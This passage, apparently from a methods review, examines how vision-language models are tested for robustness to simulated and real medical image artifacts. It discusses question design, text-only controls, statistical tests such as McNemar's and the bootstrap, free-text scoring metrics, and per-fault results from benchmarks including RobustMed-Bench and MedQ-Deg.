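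The benchmark's size also limits how carefully the radiologists can have reviewed it. About 20,600 degraded pairs remain, so each radiologist must have gone through roughly 22,500. At 15 seconds per pair, that would take more than 90 hours. MedQ-Deg also includes 28 pairs with questions about image quality, and degrading the image can change the correct answers.

A stricter check is practical for a smaller test. An expert reader answers each question from the degraded image without having seen the clean one, since knowing where a lesion is makes it easier to find. The reader should also point to the evidence, because half of all guesses on yes/no questions are right. Other experts answer the same questions from the clean images. If accuracy is 95% on clean images and 88% on degraded ones, the artifact lowers expert accuracy by 7 points. A model whose accuracy also drops by 7 points handles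 the artifact about as well as the experts, while a 20-point drop needs another explanation.

### Comparing simulated faults with real ones

Readable images can still be unrealistic. Liu and colleagues tested how realistic MedQ-Deg's simulated images are by comparing 2,000 of them with 2,000 real degraded images in two ways.

First, Liu and colleagues ran all the images through BiomedCLIP, the contrastive model, and plotted the resulting vectors with t-SNE, which usually places similar vectors close together on a flat map. Real and simulated images overlapped within each modality's cluster, and the researchers conclude that the two are nearly indistinguishable to BiomedCLIP.

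The overlap is weak evidence that each artifact is realistic. BiomedCLIP was trained to match images with captions, which mostly describe the anatomy and the disease, so an MRI scan with a crude artifact may still appear near other MRI scans. The plot also has no clean images for comparison. If clean scans overlapped with the real degraded ones just as much, the overlap would be little evidence that the artifacts are realistic. A more demanding test would train a classifier to distinguish real from simulated examples of one artifact in one modality, such as low-dose noise in chest CT. Accuracy near 50% would mean the classifier found no difference.

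Second, they compared how the models ranked on simulated and real images, both mild and severe. The order stayed mostly the same. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 remained at the top, DeepSeek-VL2 remained at the bottom, and only a few adjacent models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, swapped places. A hospital choosing between these models could therefore get a similar order from simulated images. But they don't report a rank correlation, where the real images came from, or who sorted them into mild and severe. In the paper's table of overall accuracy, InternVL3-78B leads at every level and GPT-5 is fifth or sixth, so the ranking comparison probably used different models, questions or averages.

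Models can rank in the same order under simulated and real faults even when the simulated drop in scores is the wrong size. Suppose model A scores 80% on clean images and model B scores 70%. If the simulation lowers them to 76% and 66%, while real faults lower them to 62% and 55%, the order is the same but the simulated drops are much smaller than the real ones.

The model rankings would probably hold even with a poor simulation. In MedQ-Deg, clean accuracy ranges from 43% to 74% across the 40 models, while every model loses between 3 and 9 points at L2, so the ranking on degraded images is mostly the ranking on clean ones. Testing the simulation itself would require comparing the accuracy drops from simulated and real artifacts, using real images of the same patient with and without the artifact.

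Both MR-ART and the public Copenhagen dataset contain such pairs for MRI motion. The Copenhagen dataset covers 22 healthy people who nodded and shook their heads during four kinds of brain scan. Because they were healthy, their scans, like those in MR-ART, can't be used to test whether a model misses disease. Marchetto and colleagues, who used the Copenhagen dataset, warn that simulated motion is often too simplistic.

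### Faults that occur together

Real images often have several faults at once. A very ill patient who has a chest X-ray in bed may be turned to one side and unable to take a deep breath, and the image may also be underexposed. A CT slice of a large patient with a hip implant can have both grain and metal streaks. Cheng and colleagues' simulation adds one fault at a time, which they name as a limitation. Liu and colleagues also assign a single fault to each degraded sample.

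Faults that are mild on their own can be serious together. Suppose a lesion differs from its surroundings by 30 grey levels and the noise is 10, giving a contrast-to-noise ratio of 3. Scatter that halves the contrast reduces the ratio to 1.5, and so does a lower dose that doubles the noise. Together they reduce it to 0.75, and a small lesion may disappear. Testers therefore can't add up the drops from separate tests, and readers have to judge the combined faults again, even if each fault alone was at L1.

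Cheng and colleagues ran one test on real combined faults, using photographs of the retina from 147 Chinese hospitals. Ophthalmologists had graded the photographs for diabetic eye disease and marked some as ungradable. Most models were less accurate on the poor but gradable photographs than on the good ones, and MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% in relative terms. But the good and poor photographs showed different eyes, so some of the difference may come from harder cases.

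To simulate several faults at once, testers should add them in the order they arise. In CT, for example, they should add both the effects of metal and low-dose noise to the sinogram, before reconstruction.

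## Designing and scoring the question-answering test

Once the degraded images are ready, the tester has to choose questions, run the model and score its answers. Mistakes at this stage can hide a real drop in performance or create a false one.

### Choosing questions that need the image

An image fault can only affect questions that the model answers from the image. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) sorted 286 questions by how much they needed the image. Of these, 5.2% didn't need it, 45.8% needed it together with the text, and 49.0% depended mainly on it.

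The wording of a question can reveal the answer even when the question seems to require an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray collection. Without any images, the model beat radiologists by more than 10% on average on held-out questions.

Some clues that let a model answer without the image are easy to remove. *NeuroQA* (2026), a brain MRI benchmark, has equal numbers of yes and no answers and spreads correct options evenly across the answer positions. Its text-only accuracy is 5 points above guessing, compared with 24 and 27 points on two other medical collections.

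Text printed inside the image can also reveal the answer, and *MedQA-MM* (2026) uses a language model to check for this. If blur makes such text unreadable in a robustness test, the drop in score partly measures how well the model reads.

Some questions require the image but little of its detail. VQA-RAD, a common radiology collection, has 430 closed test questions (those with a fixed set of answers), 32 of which ask about the modality. A model can usually recognise an MRI scan despite ghosting, so including these questions makes the average drop in score smaller. Testers should report results on them separately from results on questions about disease.

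It is also a mistake to keep only the questions that the model answered correctly on the clean images. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on any run. Its score on the selected questions would start at 100% and fall to about 80% on a second run, even with the same clean images.

### The text-only control

To measure how much the images contribute, the tester asks the same questions with and without them. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025) did this with 233 questions from the Japanese radiology board examination in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*. OpenAI's o3 answered 72% correctly with the images and 67% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more, scoring 70% with the images and 59% without them, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better without them.

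If a fault made every image useless and o3 answered from the text alone, its score would fall by only about 5 points. It could still score below its text-only result, because a misleading image can reduce accuracy more than a missing one.

The 5-point gap is uncertain. Hirano and colleagues report p = 0.126, which implies that o3 got 32 questions right only with the images and 20 right only without them. They ran each question once, so some of these 52 differences may be random variation in o3's answers.

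Scores on a text-only test also depend on whether the prompt says the image is missing. Hirano and colleagues told the models that they would get no images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when they told it to guess without the image than when they omitted the image without saying so. Without such a warning, four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks at the high end. A text-only test that mentions the missing image may therefore underestimate how well models can answer from the text alone.

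Using a blank image or another patient's image avoids this difference, because the prompt can stay the same. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports both controls on 100 questions from each of four collections. On VQA-RAD, the untuned model scored 54% with the right images, 44% with blank ones and 45% with shuffled ones. On PMC-VQA, it scored 50%, 29% and 25%. Because these drops are larger, an image fault could lower the score further on PMC-VQA than on VQA-RAD.

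Asadi and colleagues go further and remove every question that any of the tested models answered correctly without the image. This left 240 of the 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy collection. GPT-5.1 then scored 15.4% with the images, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter removes lucky guesses as well as questions that really can be answered without the image, so the wording of the remaining questions probably often points to a wrong answer. A gentler approach is to keep all the questions and report the drop in accuracy separately for those that the model can and can't answer from the text.

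### Running the paired test

The paired design removes most of the variation in difficulty between questions. If a model scores about 75% on two unrelated sets of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference between the scores is 4.3 points. If the tester instead asks the same 200 questions twice and 11% of the answers change between right and wrong, the standard error is about 2.3 points.

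The procedure is as follows:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt, the image size and the file format.
2. Ask each question about the clean image, the degraded image and a blank or unrelated image, each time in a new conversation.
3. Mix the conditions in random order, so that a change in the service doesn't affect only one of them.
4. Repeat every condition several times, and compare the clean runs with each other.
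5. Save the full answers and label each as right, wrong, refused, "image unreadable" or impossible to parse.

The model version matters because companies update their models. Anthropic upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet while Cheng and colleagues were running their experiment, so they tested both versions.

The prompt can affect a model's results more than the image artifact does. On chest X-rays with weak simulated motion, GPT-4o detected 80.9% of diseased cases when Cheng and colleagues allowed it to answer only with a category, but 33.1% when they asked it to reason step by step. They attribute such declines to more frequent refusals.

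The severity of each distortion should be fixed too. *Beyond the Hype* (Nan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) kept the same questions for its degraded CT images but drew the strength of each distortion at random, for example a blur of 3 to 10 pixels, so its score mixes mild and severe cases.

Running the model twice on the same clean images shows how often its answers change without any artifact. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of null test, comparing two samples from one model. If 6% of answers change between two clean runs and 8% change between clean and degraded images, most of the changes seen with degraded images are probably random.

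Cheng and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the answers, to 0 or near 0 where they could. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to reduce noise, because this also changes the model's behaviour. It is better to use the setting the hospital would use and average the scores from repeated answers to each question.

### Refusals and unusable answers

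Cheng and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into four groups: normal, diseased, poor image quality, and refusal or referral to a specialist. They counted the last two groups as wrong, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate cautious models. It can even reverse the direction of a result, as in this invented example with 200 images:

| | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 130 | 136 |
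| Wrong | 30 | 50 |
| Refused | 40 | 14 |
| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 65% | 68% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 81% | 73% |

The fault improves the model's score on the first measure, although its answers have become less reliable. Something similar may have happened in the study. GPT-4o's accuracy in detecting brain tumours rose by a relative 8.9% after Cheng and colleagues added a bias field, and they suggest that it answered more of the questions. Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead, since a model can raise it by refusing the hard cases. Testers should therefore publish all the counts.

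Testers should count format failures separately because the test software can cause them. Hirano and colleagues asked for a last line in the form "ANSWER: x", which a program can easily find. If a degraded image leads to longer reasoning, the response may reach the length limit before that line appears. The tester can then raise the limit and rerun the question. Hirano and colleagues also told the models to choose an answer even if unsure. This is reasonable if readers have confirmed that the images are readable, but it prevents a model from reporting that an image is unusable.

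A model's conclusion sometimes contradicts its reasoning. When Cheng and colleagues asked MedGemma to reason step by step about chest X-rays, this happened in 20.4% of cases on the original images and 42.7% on images with weak motion artifacts. The tester should decide in advance which of the two to score, normally the conclusion, and report the contradictions separately.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and the guessing floor

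Cheng and colleagues divide the change in accuracy by the accuracy on clean images. In their example, a fall from 0.7 to 0.5 is a relative drop of 28.6% and an absolute drop of 20 percentage points. But half of their images were diseased, so guessing would score 0.5, and the model in the example has lost its entire advantage over guessing.

The share of above-chance performance that a model loses is

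(A_clean − A_degraded) / (A_clean − g)

where A is accuracy and g is the score from guessing. For the example, this gives 100%.

A weak model can look robust because its accuracy is already close to chance. If model A falls from 80% to 70% on yes/no questions and model B falls from 54% to 52%, B has the smaller absolute and relative drop. But B has lost half of its above-chance performance, while A has lost a third. A model that always answers "diseased" would score 50% on both versions and show no drop. Llama 3.2 came close to this, and Cheng and colleagues sensibly left models near 50% out of their main robustness figure. The formula becomes unstable for such models because its denominator is close to zero.

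The floor also depends on the mix of answers. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025), 28.1% of the test images are normal. GPT-5 scored 27.5% on questions about whether an image shows an abnormality, about the same as a model that always answers "no". A fault that made GPT-5 answer "yes" more often, even at random, would raise its score. Reporting accuracy separately for normal and diseased images would reveal this.

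### The counts behind RobustMed-Bench's percentages

Xu and colleagues report accuracy to two decimal places, which suggests more precision than the test has. Their base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 77.05% on clean MRI images, 75.41% with banding, 70.49% with motion and 54.10% with aliasing. These percentages fit 47, 46, 43 and 33 right answers to 61 closed questions, so the 1.64-point drop from banding amounts to one fewer right answer.

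Most of the other models' MRI percentages match a whole number of right answers out of 122, so the base model's figures probably come from a smaller set of questions. Some scores for methods that repair the images' encoding, such as 60.26% and 77.00%, don't match any whole number of right answers out of 61. These scores may be averages over several runs, but Xu and colleagues don't explain them.

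McNemar's exact test is suitable for checking whether such a drop could be chance. It ignores questions with the same result on both versions and uses only those that changed. Suppose the model loses b questions (right on the clean image, wrong on the degraded one) and gains c (the reverse). If the fault has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With n = b + c changes and m as the smaller of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

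p = 2 · Σ C(n, k) / 2ⁿ, with k running from 0 to m

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If b and c are equal, p is 1.

Xu and colleagues publish only the totals, not b and c, so the splits here are invented. Motion produced a net loss of 4 questions. If the model lost 6 and gained 2, the sum is (1 + 8 + 28)/256, and p is twice that, or 0.29. Aliasing produced a net loss of 14. If the model lost 16 and gained 2, p is 0.001.

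The totals still limit the possible p-values. The p-value is smallest if the model also got wrong, on the images with artifacts, every question it had got wrong on the clean images, and largest if it got all of those questions right.

| Fault | Right on clean | Right on degraded | Smallest p | Largest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI banding | 47 of 61 | 46 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MRI motion | 47 of 61 | 43 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
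| MRI aliasing | 47 of 61 | 33 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| CT low dose | 97 of 132 | 87 | 0.002 | 0.31 |
| CT sparse view | 97 of 132 | 79 | Below 0.0001 | 0.07 |
| X-ray movement | 64 of 72 | 58 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

At the usual 5% level, only aliasing has a significant effect whatever the split. The 6.56-point motion drop can't be significant. With the invented split of 6 and 2, its 95% confidence interval runs roughly from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 15. Motion may well lower accuracy, but 61 questions are too few to show it.

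In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found that the exact test is too conservative. At a nominal 5% level, its false positive rate was barely above 3%, even with 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. For the split of 6 and 2, this lowers the p-value from 0.29 to 0.18, which doesn't change the conclusion.

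Testing many faults and models also produces false alarms. Five models and six faults give 30 comparisons, and one or two would be significant by chance even if no fault had any effect. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for this correction and for McNemar's test. Chandrahas applied the correction to a published ranking of nine language models on about 14,000 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

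### How many questions a test needs

The sample size depends on the drop δ that the tester wants to detect and on the share d of answers that change between right and wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% level, Miller's formula becomes approximately

n = 7.85 · d / δ²

Miller's example assumes a variance of 1/9, which for right-or-wrong answers means that about 11% of answers change. Detecting a 3-point drop then takes about 969 questions. If 5% of answers change, about 440 are enough, but if 20% change, about 1,740 are needed. At 11%, a test with 200 images can reliably detect only drops of about 6.6 points or more. A pilot run is the best way to estimate the share of answers that change.

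Asking each question several times helps when the model's answers vary a lot. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, asking each one ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The tester has to average the ten answers to each question first, because they don't count as ten separate questions.

Questions about the same image aren't independent, since one streak artifact can cause several wrong answers. RadImageNet-VQA has 9,000 questions on 1,000 images. If results on the same image have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 8 × 0.2 = 2.6 times as large as for independent questions, so the 9,000 questions provide only about as much information as 3,500 independent ones. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors more than three times too small. McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, so with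 several questions per image it is better to resample whole images, or whole patients if some patients have several images.

To claim that a model is robust, the tester should choose a tolerable drop beforehand, such as 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the measured drop stays below it. A non-significant drop isn't enough to show robustness.

### Why 1,000 bootstrap samples are not 1,000 patients

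Cheng and colleagues had 200 images for each modality and estimated the uncertainty in their scores with the bootstrap, a standard method. They drew 200 results at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and calculated the accuracy of the draw. They repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of these accuracies estimates how much the score would vary with a different set of 200 images. For an accuracy of 70%, the spread is about 3.2 percentage points.

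They then compared the clean and degraded results with a t-test, apparently treating the 1,000 accuracies in each condition as independent observations. A t-test divides the spread by the square root of the number of observations, so the uncertainty of each average shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.1, and the uncertainty of the difference shrinks to about 0.15. One changed answer among 200 images moves the accuracy by 0.5 points, which is more than three times this uncertainty. The t-test would therefore give p of roughly 0.001, while McNemar's test gives p = 1 for the same change.

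With 10,000 bootstrap samples, the p-value would be practically zero, even with no more images tested. This probably explains why p < 0.001 is the default in the study's main figure, where only the exceptions are labeled. Some of the large changes may well be real, but the p-values can't separate them from the small ones. The published confidence intervals, often about 5 points either way, are a better guide, although they don't use the pairing between the two versions of each image. The bootstrap would work well if each draw took both versions of an image together and the tester calculated the drop. The middle 95% of the 1,000 drops would then be a confidence interval.

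### Scoring free text

Closed questions are easy to score, but doctors often want an answer in words. Xu and colleagues score these answers with ROUGE-1, which counts the words shared with a reference answer, and BLEU, which also counts shared sequences, usually of up to four words.

BLEU and ROUGE can both miss a reversed finding. If the reference is "There is a nodule in the left lung" and the model writes "There is no nodule in the left lung", seven of the eight words match, so ROUGE-1 is 0.88 and BLEU is about 0.59. Writing "right" instead of "left" would also get a ROUGE-1 of 0.88. The correct answer "Left pulmonary nodule" gets only 0.36, because it shares just two words with the reference. An artifact that makes a model miss the nodule may therefore barely change its score, while one that only changes the model's wording may look harmful.

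Different text scores can move in opposite directions. When Xu and colleagues added motion to MRI scans, the ROUGE-1 score of Lingshu-7B, a medical model, fell by 4.45 points, while its "recall" score rose by 0.52.

A language model can also judge whether the answer matches the reference in meaning. Butsanets and colleagues checked their judge against two human reviewers on 380 answers and found agreement in 90.6% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72. This method is much better than counting words, but the judge's verdicts still differed from the reviewers' on about 36 answers.

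If a judge wrongly accepts 9.4% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 9.4% of good ones, a true drop of 10 points shrinks to about 8. Error rates that differ between the two versions are worse, because they can create an apparent drop. For example, a judge might reject vague answers, which a model may give more often when the image is poor. The judge should therefore not know which version an answer belongs to, and its instructions should state that a reversed finding or the wrong side makes an answer wrong. Before using the judge, the tester can reverse the finding in a set of correct answers and count how many the judge still accepts.

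## How question answering degrades under each fault

Most published scores for single faults come from RobustMed-Bench, which Xu and colleagues released in December 2025. They took 707 CT, 343 MRI and 450 X-ray questions from SLAKE, a public collection of medical images with written questions, and added one fault at a time to the images. About 36% of the questions are closed, and the rest ask for free text. They did their most thorough testing on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general open-source model from 2025, which they also ran on four-option questions from a second collection, OmniMed.

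The table gives the model's drops in points, with ROUGE-1 as the score for free text.

| Fault | Closed questions, SLAKE | Free text, SLAKE (ROUGE-1) | Four options, OmniMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI motion | 6.56 | 6.44 | 4.91 |
| MRI aliasing | 22.95 | 27.59 | 24.85 |
| MRI banding | 1.64 | 2.09 | 4.29 |
| CT sparse view | 13.63 | 12.37 | 6.90 |
| CT low dose | 7.57 | 9.54 | 11.58 |
| X-ray movement | 8.33 | 5.85 | 6.11 |

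On clean SLAKE images, the model correctly answered 77.05% of closed questions about MRI, 73.48% about CT and 88.89% about X-ray. The paper's main text swaps the two kinds of SLAKE question when discussing these drops, but its tables and description of the metrics match the columns above.

Xu and colleagues used several severity levels but report only one score per fault, and they do not describe checking whether doctors could still read the images. Scores may therefore have dropped more under some faults because they applied those faults more strongly.

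Cheng and colleagues (November 2025) asked models only whether an image was normal or diseased. They used 200 images per modality, half of them diseased, and tested GPT-4o (August 2024), two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June and October 2024), Llama 3.2, MedGemma and the contrastive model BiomedCLIP.

Average accuracy on the clean images was 64.5% for MRI, 60.2% for OCT and 60.4% for X-ray. Weak artifacts lowered it by 3.34%, 9.06% and 10.46% in relative terms, or roughly 2, 5 and 6 percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, so the X-ray loss is more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. This comparison is approximate because the study counts refusals as errors, so a model that refuses often can score below 50%.

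### MRI motion, aliasing and banding

Motion has the most consistent effect of the three MRI faults in RobustMed-Bench. Xu and colleagues found that closed-question scores fell by 5.74 points for InternVL3-9B, 7.37 for the medical model Lingshu-7B and 4.10 for GPT-4o-Mini, close to Qwen's 6.56. A loss of 4 to 7 points is a fair estimate for small models of 2024 and 2025, although these figures all come from the same 122 closed questions or about half of them. Free-text drops varied more, from 4.45 points for Lingshu to 10.72 for GPT-4o-Mini. Xu and colleagues describe the simulated motion as ghosts that blur anatomical detail, so these results are also the closest published substitute for ghosting scores.

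Aliasing caused by far the largest drops. Xu and colleagues explain that the overlapping anatomy destroys the structure of the whole image, while the other faults affect only detail and resolution.

| Model | Closed MRI questions, clean | With aliasing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 91.80% | 56.56% | 35.24 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 80.33% | 54.10% | 26.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.05% | 54.10% | 22.95 |
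| InternVL3-9B | 77.05% | 59.84% | 17.21 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 74.59% | 59.02% | 15.57 |

All five models fell to between 54% and 60%, from clean scores of 75% to 92%. If most of the closed questions have two possible answers, that is not far above guessing. The size of the drop then mainly reflects how well the model did on clean images, so a small drop does not make GPT-4o-Mini the most robust model here. Lingshu had the highest clean score, partly because its developers had trained it on SLAKE data.

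It is hard to say how much of this loss a hospital should expect. A radiographer who sees anatomy folded over the organ of interest would usually repeat the scan with a larger field of view. The loss could be much smaller when the fold-over is mild and at the edge of the image.

Part of the drop in free-text scores under aliasing may come from the wording of the answers rather than from vision. Qwen's ROUGE-1 score fell from 45.95 to 18.36. When Xu and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, the score on the same aliased images rose to 31.12, while accuracy on closed questions stayed at 54.10%. The examples probably helped the model phrase its answers more like the references, since they didn't make the images clearer.

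Banding did little harm to most models. GPT-4o-Mini's closed accuracy didn't change, and InternVL3 and Lingshu lost 2.46 and 3.28 points. GPT-5-Mini lost 7.38 points, the most of the five, but its free-text score fell by only 0.68, so the larger drop looks more like chance than a particular vulnerability to banding. It is unclear which kind of banding these scores describe.

### Bias fields, ghosting and undersampling

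MedQ-Deg (Liu and colleagues, March 2026) includes all three of these MRI faults (ghosting, bias fields and undersampling), but its tables don't give accuracy for each one. They report accuracy only by severity level or by broad category, such as "artifacts" or "noise". Heat maps show the results for single faults, with red for a loss of accuracy and green for no effect or a slight gain.

The numbers underlying the maps would be uncertain anyway for the rarer faults. MedQ-Deg has 352 ghosting samples across two severity levels, or about 176 per level if they divide evenly. With that many questions, a single model would have to lose roughly 7 points before the drop could be distinguished from chance, and most models lost less than that across the whole benchmark. Bias fields and undersampling have more samples, so their results should be somewhat steadier.

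Cheng and colleagues report the only clear figure for bias fields, a gain in GPT-4o's accuracy that probably has more to do with how often it refuses to answer than with how well it reads the images. No suite gives a separate figure for undersampling.

*Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) applied seven simulated artifacts to brain scans and examined the output of five image encoders, without asking questions about the scans. One measure, linear CKA, compares how an encoder arranges a set of scans before and after the artifact, where 1 means the same arrangement. The other, RankMe, estimates how many independent dimensions the encoder's output uses. These measures can show that an artifact disturbs the encoder, but the encoder's output can change a lot without changing the answer to a particular question.

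### CT with too few views or too low a dose

Sparse-view CT is the fault for which Xu and colleagues compare all five models in their main paper.

| Model | Closed, clean | Closed, sparse view | Drop | Free text, clean | Free text, sparse view | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 79.64% | 78.21% | 1.43 | 49.23 | 42.78 | 6.45 |
| Lingshu-7B | 78.57% | 77.14% | 1.43 | 75.10 | 59.78 | 15.32 |
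| GPT-4o-Mini | 70.71% | 65.71% | 5.00 | 34.78 | 29.11 | 5.67 |
| InternVL3-9B | 75.71% | 64.29% | 11.42 | 37.67 | 24.90 | 12.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.93% | 60.71% | 13.22 | 44.98 | 31.89 | 13.09 |

These accuracies are consistent with a set of 280 closed questions. On the degraded images, GPT-5-Mini and Lingshu each answered four fewer questions correctly, and Qwen answered 37 fewer. Qwen's drop differs slightly from the 13.63 points in the first table because that figure apparently comes from a smaller set of 132 questions.

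For InternVL3, the paper's supplement reports 78.57% on clean images and 67.86% with sparse views, instead of 75.71% and 64.29%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Both versions show a drop of about 11 points, so the comparison between clean and sparse-view images still holds. But the two reports of the same test differ by about 3 points, which is more than several of the drops in this benchmark.

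Lingshu's closed accuracy barely moved, but its free-text score fell more in absolute terms than any other model's. It may have learned during training which answers SLAKE's closed questions usually have, so it could often answer them without using the image. Even its degraded free-text score of 59.78 is higher than every other model's clean score, though familiarity with SLAKE's wording could account for much of that lead. Its relative loss in free text was 20%, compared with 34% for InternVL3 and 29% for Qwen. Lingshu would therefore rank joint first for robustness by closed accuracy, last by absolute free-text loss and in the middle by relative free-text loss.

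Low-dose noise lowered most models' scores less than sparse views did. On closed questions, GPT-5-Mini lost 0.35 points, which is one answer. GPT-4o-Mini lost 2.85, Lingshu 2.86, InternVL3 7.14 and Qwen 7.57. Lingshu was the exception, losing twice as much on closed questions to low dose as to sparse views, though the difference was between eight answers and four.

The order reversed when Xu and colleagues tested Qwen on OmniMed. Low-dose noise lowered accuracy from 54.68% to 43.10%, while sparse views lowered it only to 47.78%. The type of question may explain this. Noise hides faint differences in brightness, which matter for finding a lesion, while a question about which organ the slice shows depends more on outlines. The severity of each fault may also have differed between the two collections. These results therefore don't show that either fault is generally worse for VLMs.

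A hospital can't use the low-dose results to estimate how much performance would drop at a particular dose, because Xu and colleagues describe the noise only in words. MedQ-Deg also includes low-dose noise, but Liu and colleagues again show its effect only in the heat maps.

### No separate score for metal streaks

None of the main suites reports how CT metal streaks alone affect question answering. MedFM-Robust (Cui and colleagues, May 2026) includes metal streaks and tests five VLMs on 500 questions from OmniMedVQA, the source of the OmniMed questions, but it gives no accuracy for metal streaks or beam hardening alone. Motion blur and Gaussian blur caused the largest drops, about 8 points each, while "window level" (a badly chosen CT window) and X-ray faults had a moderate effect.

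Sparse-view scores are a poor substitute for scores on metal artifacts. With too few views, every dense edge in the slice produces faint streaks that cover most of the picture. Metal streaks are strongest close to the implant and can leave the rest of the slice nearly clean. The drop in score would depend on whether the question concerns tissue near the metal, so a single average over all questions would be of little use even if someone published one.

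### Movement, noise and exposure in radiographs

Movement in radiographs affected the models in RobustMed-Bench very unevenly. On the closed SLAKE questions, Qwen lost 8.33 points and GPT-4o-Mini lost 5.72, but GPT-5-Mini lost 2.14 and Lingshu lost none. InternVL3 gained 0.72 points, or one answer out of 140.

Xu and colleagues conclude in their supplement that movement caused no obvious loss for "the three open-source" models. This conflicts with their own results for Qwen, one of the three, which lost 6.11 points on OmniMed. They suggest that small movements can't distort the anatomy enough to stop a model from naming the organ or the modality, which is a reasonable explanation for part of the data. Questions about a hairline fracture or a small nodule would be a harder test.

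Noise caused the largest drop in accuracy that Cheng and colleagues describe for a single fault on radiographs. BiomedCLIP classified 76.0% of the clean chest X-rays correctly but only 46.6% of the noisy ones, a relative drop of 38.5%. Half of the films showed disease, so its accuracy on the noisy ones was no better than chance. The most likely explanation is that noise made the model match most of the films to the same description, regardless of how the lungs looked.

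This result probably overstates the danger of noise for VLMs in general, because it comes from one contrastive model tested at one preset strength of noise. Still, Cheng and colleagues found that across all the models, noise tended to do more harm than the other four faults, especially on X-rays. They suggest that rotation and cropping preserve more of the image's features. But rotation also lowered performance in all three modalities, probably because the models had mostly seen images in one orientation during training.

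No main suite has a separate score for realistically underexposed radiographs. Liu and colleagues simulate their "exposure" fault with gamma correction, which changes the grey levels but adds no grain, and they test it on only 518 samples across all seven modalities. Cui and colleagues include exposure variation in MedFM-Robust but don't report accuracy for it separately.

The noise test by Cheng and colleagues is therefore the closest available evidence on underexposure, though not a close match, because the noise didn't depend on how many photons each part of the film received.

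### False alarms on chest X-rays

In Cheng and colleagues' study, weak artifacts made the models miss more disease on MRI and OCT images but detect more of it on chest X-rays. The two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected a larger share of the diseased X-rays, yet their overall accuracy fell.

Sensitivity, the share of diseased films that a model detects, can rise while accuracy falls because accuracy also counts the normal films, which made up half of the set. For example, a model that correctly identifies 60 of 100 diseased films and 70 of 100 normal ones has an accuracy of 65%. If artifacts make it call more films diseased, it might identify 75 of the diseased films but only 45 of the normal ones. Its sensitivity would then rise by 15 points, while its accuracy would fall to 60%.

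Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model mistakes artifacts for lung opacity, which would fit this pattern. But the study also counts a refusal on a normal film as an error, even though a refusal is not a false alarm. Finding how many patients the model would have wrongly alarmed requires separate counts of "diseased" answers and refusals on normal films.

The study found a similar pattern in retinal photographs with real faults. The Claude models again became more sensitive without becoming more accurate, and MedGemma's specificity, the share of normal images it recognises as normal, fell by 77.5% in relative terms. This suggests that the extra "diseased" answers aren't limited to simulated artifacts, although the clean and faulty photographs showed different eyes.

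The choice of chest X-rays is a bigger problem. The normal and pneumonia films came from young children, while the COVID-19 films came from other public datasets, so a model could separate many COVID-19 films from the normal ones by the patient's size and build or the style of the image, without using signs of disease.

Differences in patient age could have a large effect on measured accuracy. Cheng and colleagues don't say how many of the 100 diseased films showed COVID-19. If 33 did and all of those came from adults, a model that called every adult diseased and every child normal would correctly classify those 33 films and all 100 normal films. Its accuracy would be 66.5%, higher than the study's average of 60.4%. It would also seem very robust to noise, because a little noise doesn't make an adult chest look like a child's.

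None of the models was built for this dataset, so they were probably less likely to rely on this shortcut than a classifier trained on it. However, a healthy toddler's chest has a relatively wide heart shadow and often a visible thymus, a gland that shrinks later in life. A model trained mostly on adult chests may mistake these features for disease even on clean films, and artifacts could then add to errors that had little to do with image quality. The rise in false alarms may therefore not carry over to healthy adults.

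The brain images may have a milder version of the same problem. They come from three sources, and only one is known to have used a contrast agent, which makes many tumours bright. If the tumour images came mainly from that source and the healthy ones from the others, a model could tell them apart partly by whether a scan looks contrast-enhanced.

### Faults that raised the score

Cropping improved tumour detection for several models. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 73.9% on cropped brain scans, a relative gain of 13.3%. This implies a score of about 65.2% on clean scans, so the gain was almost 9 percentage points.

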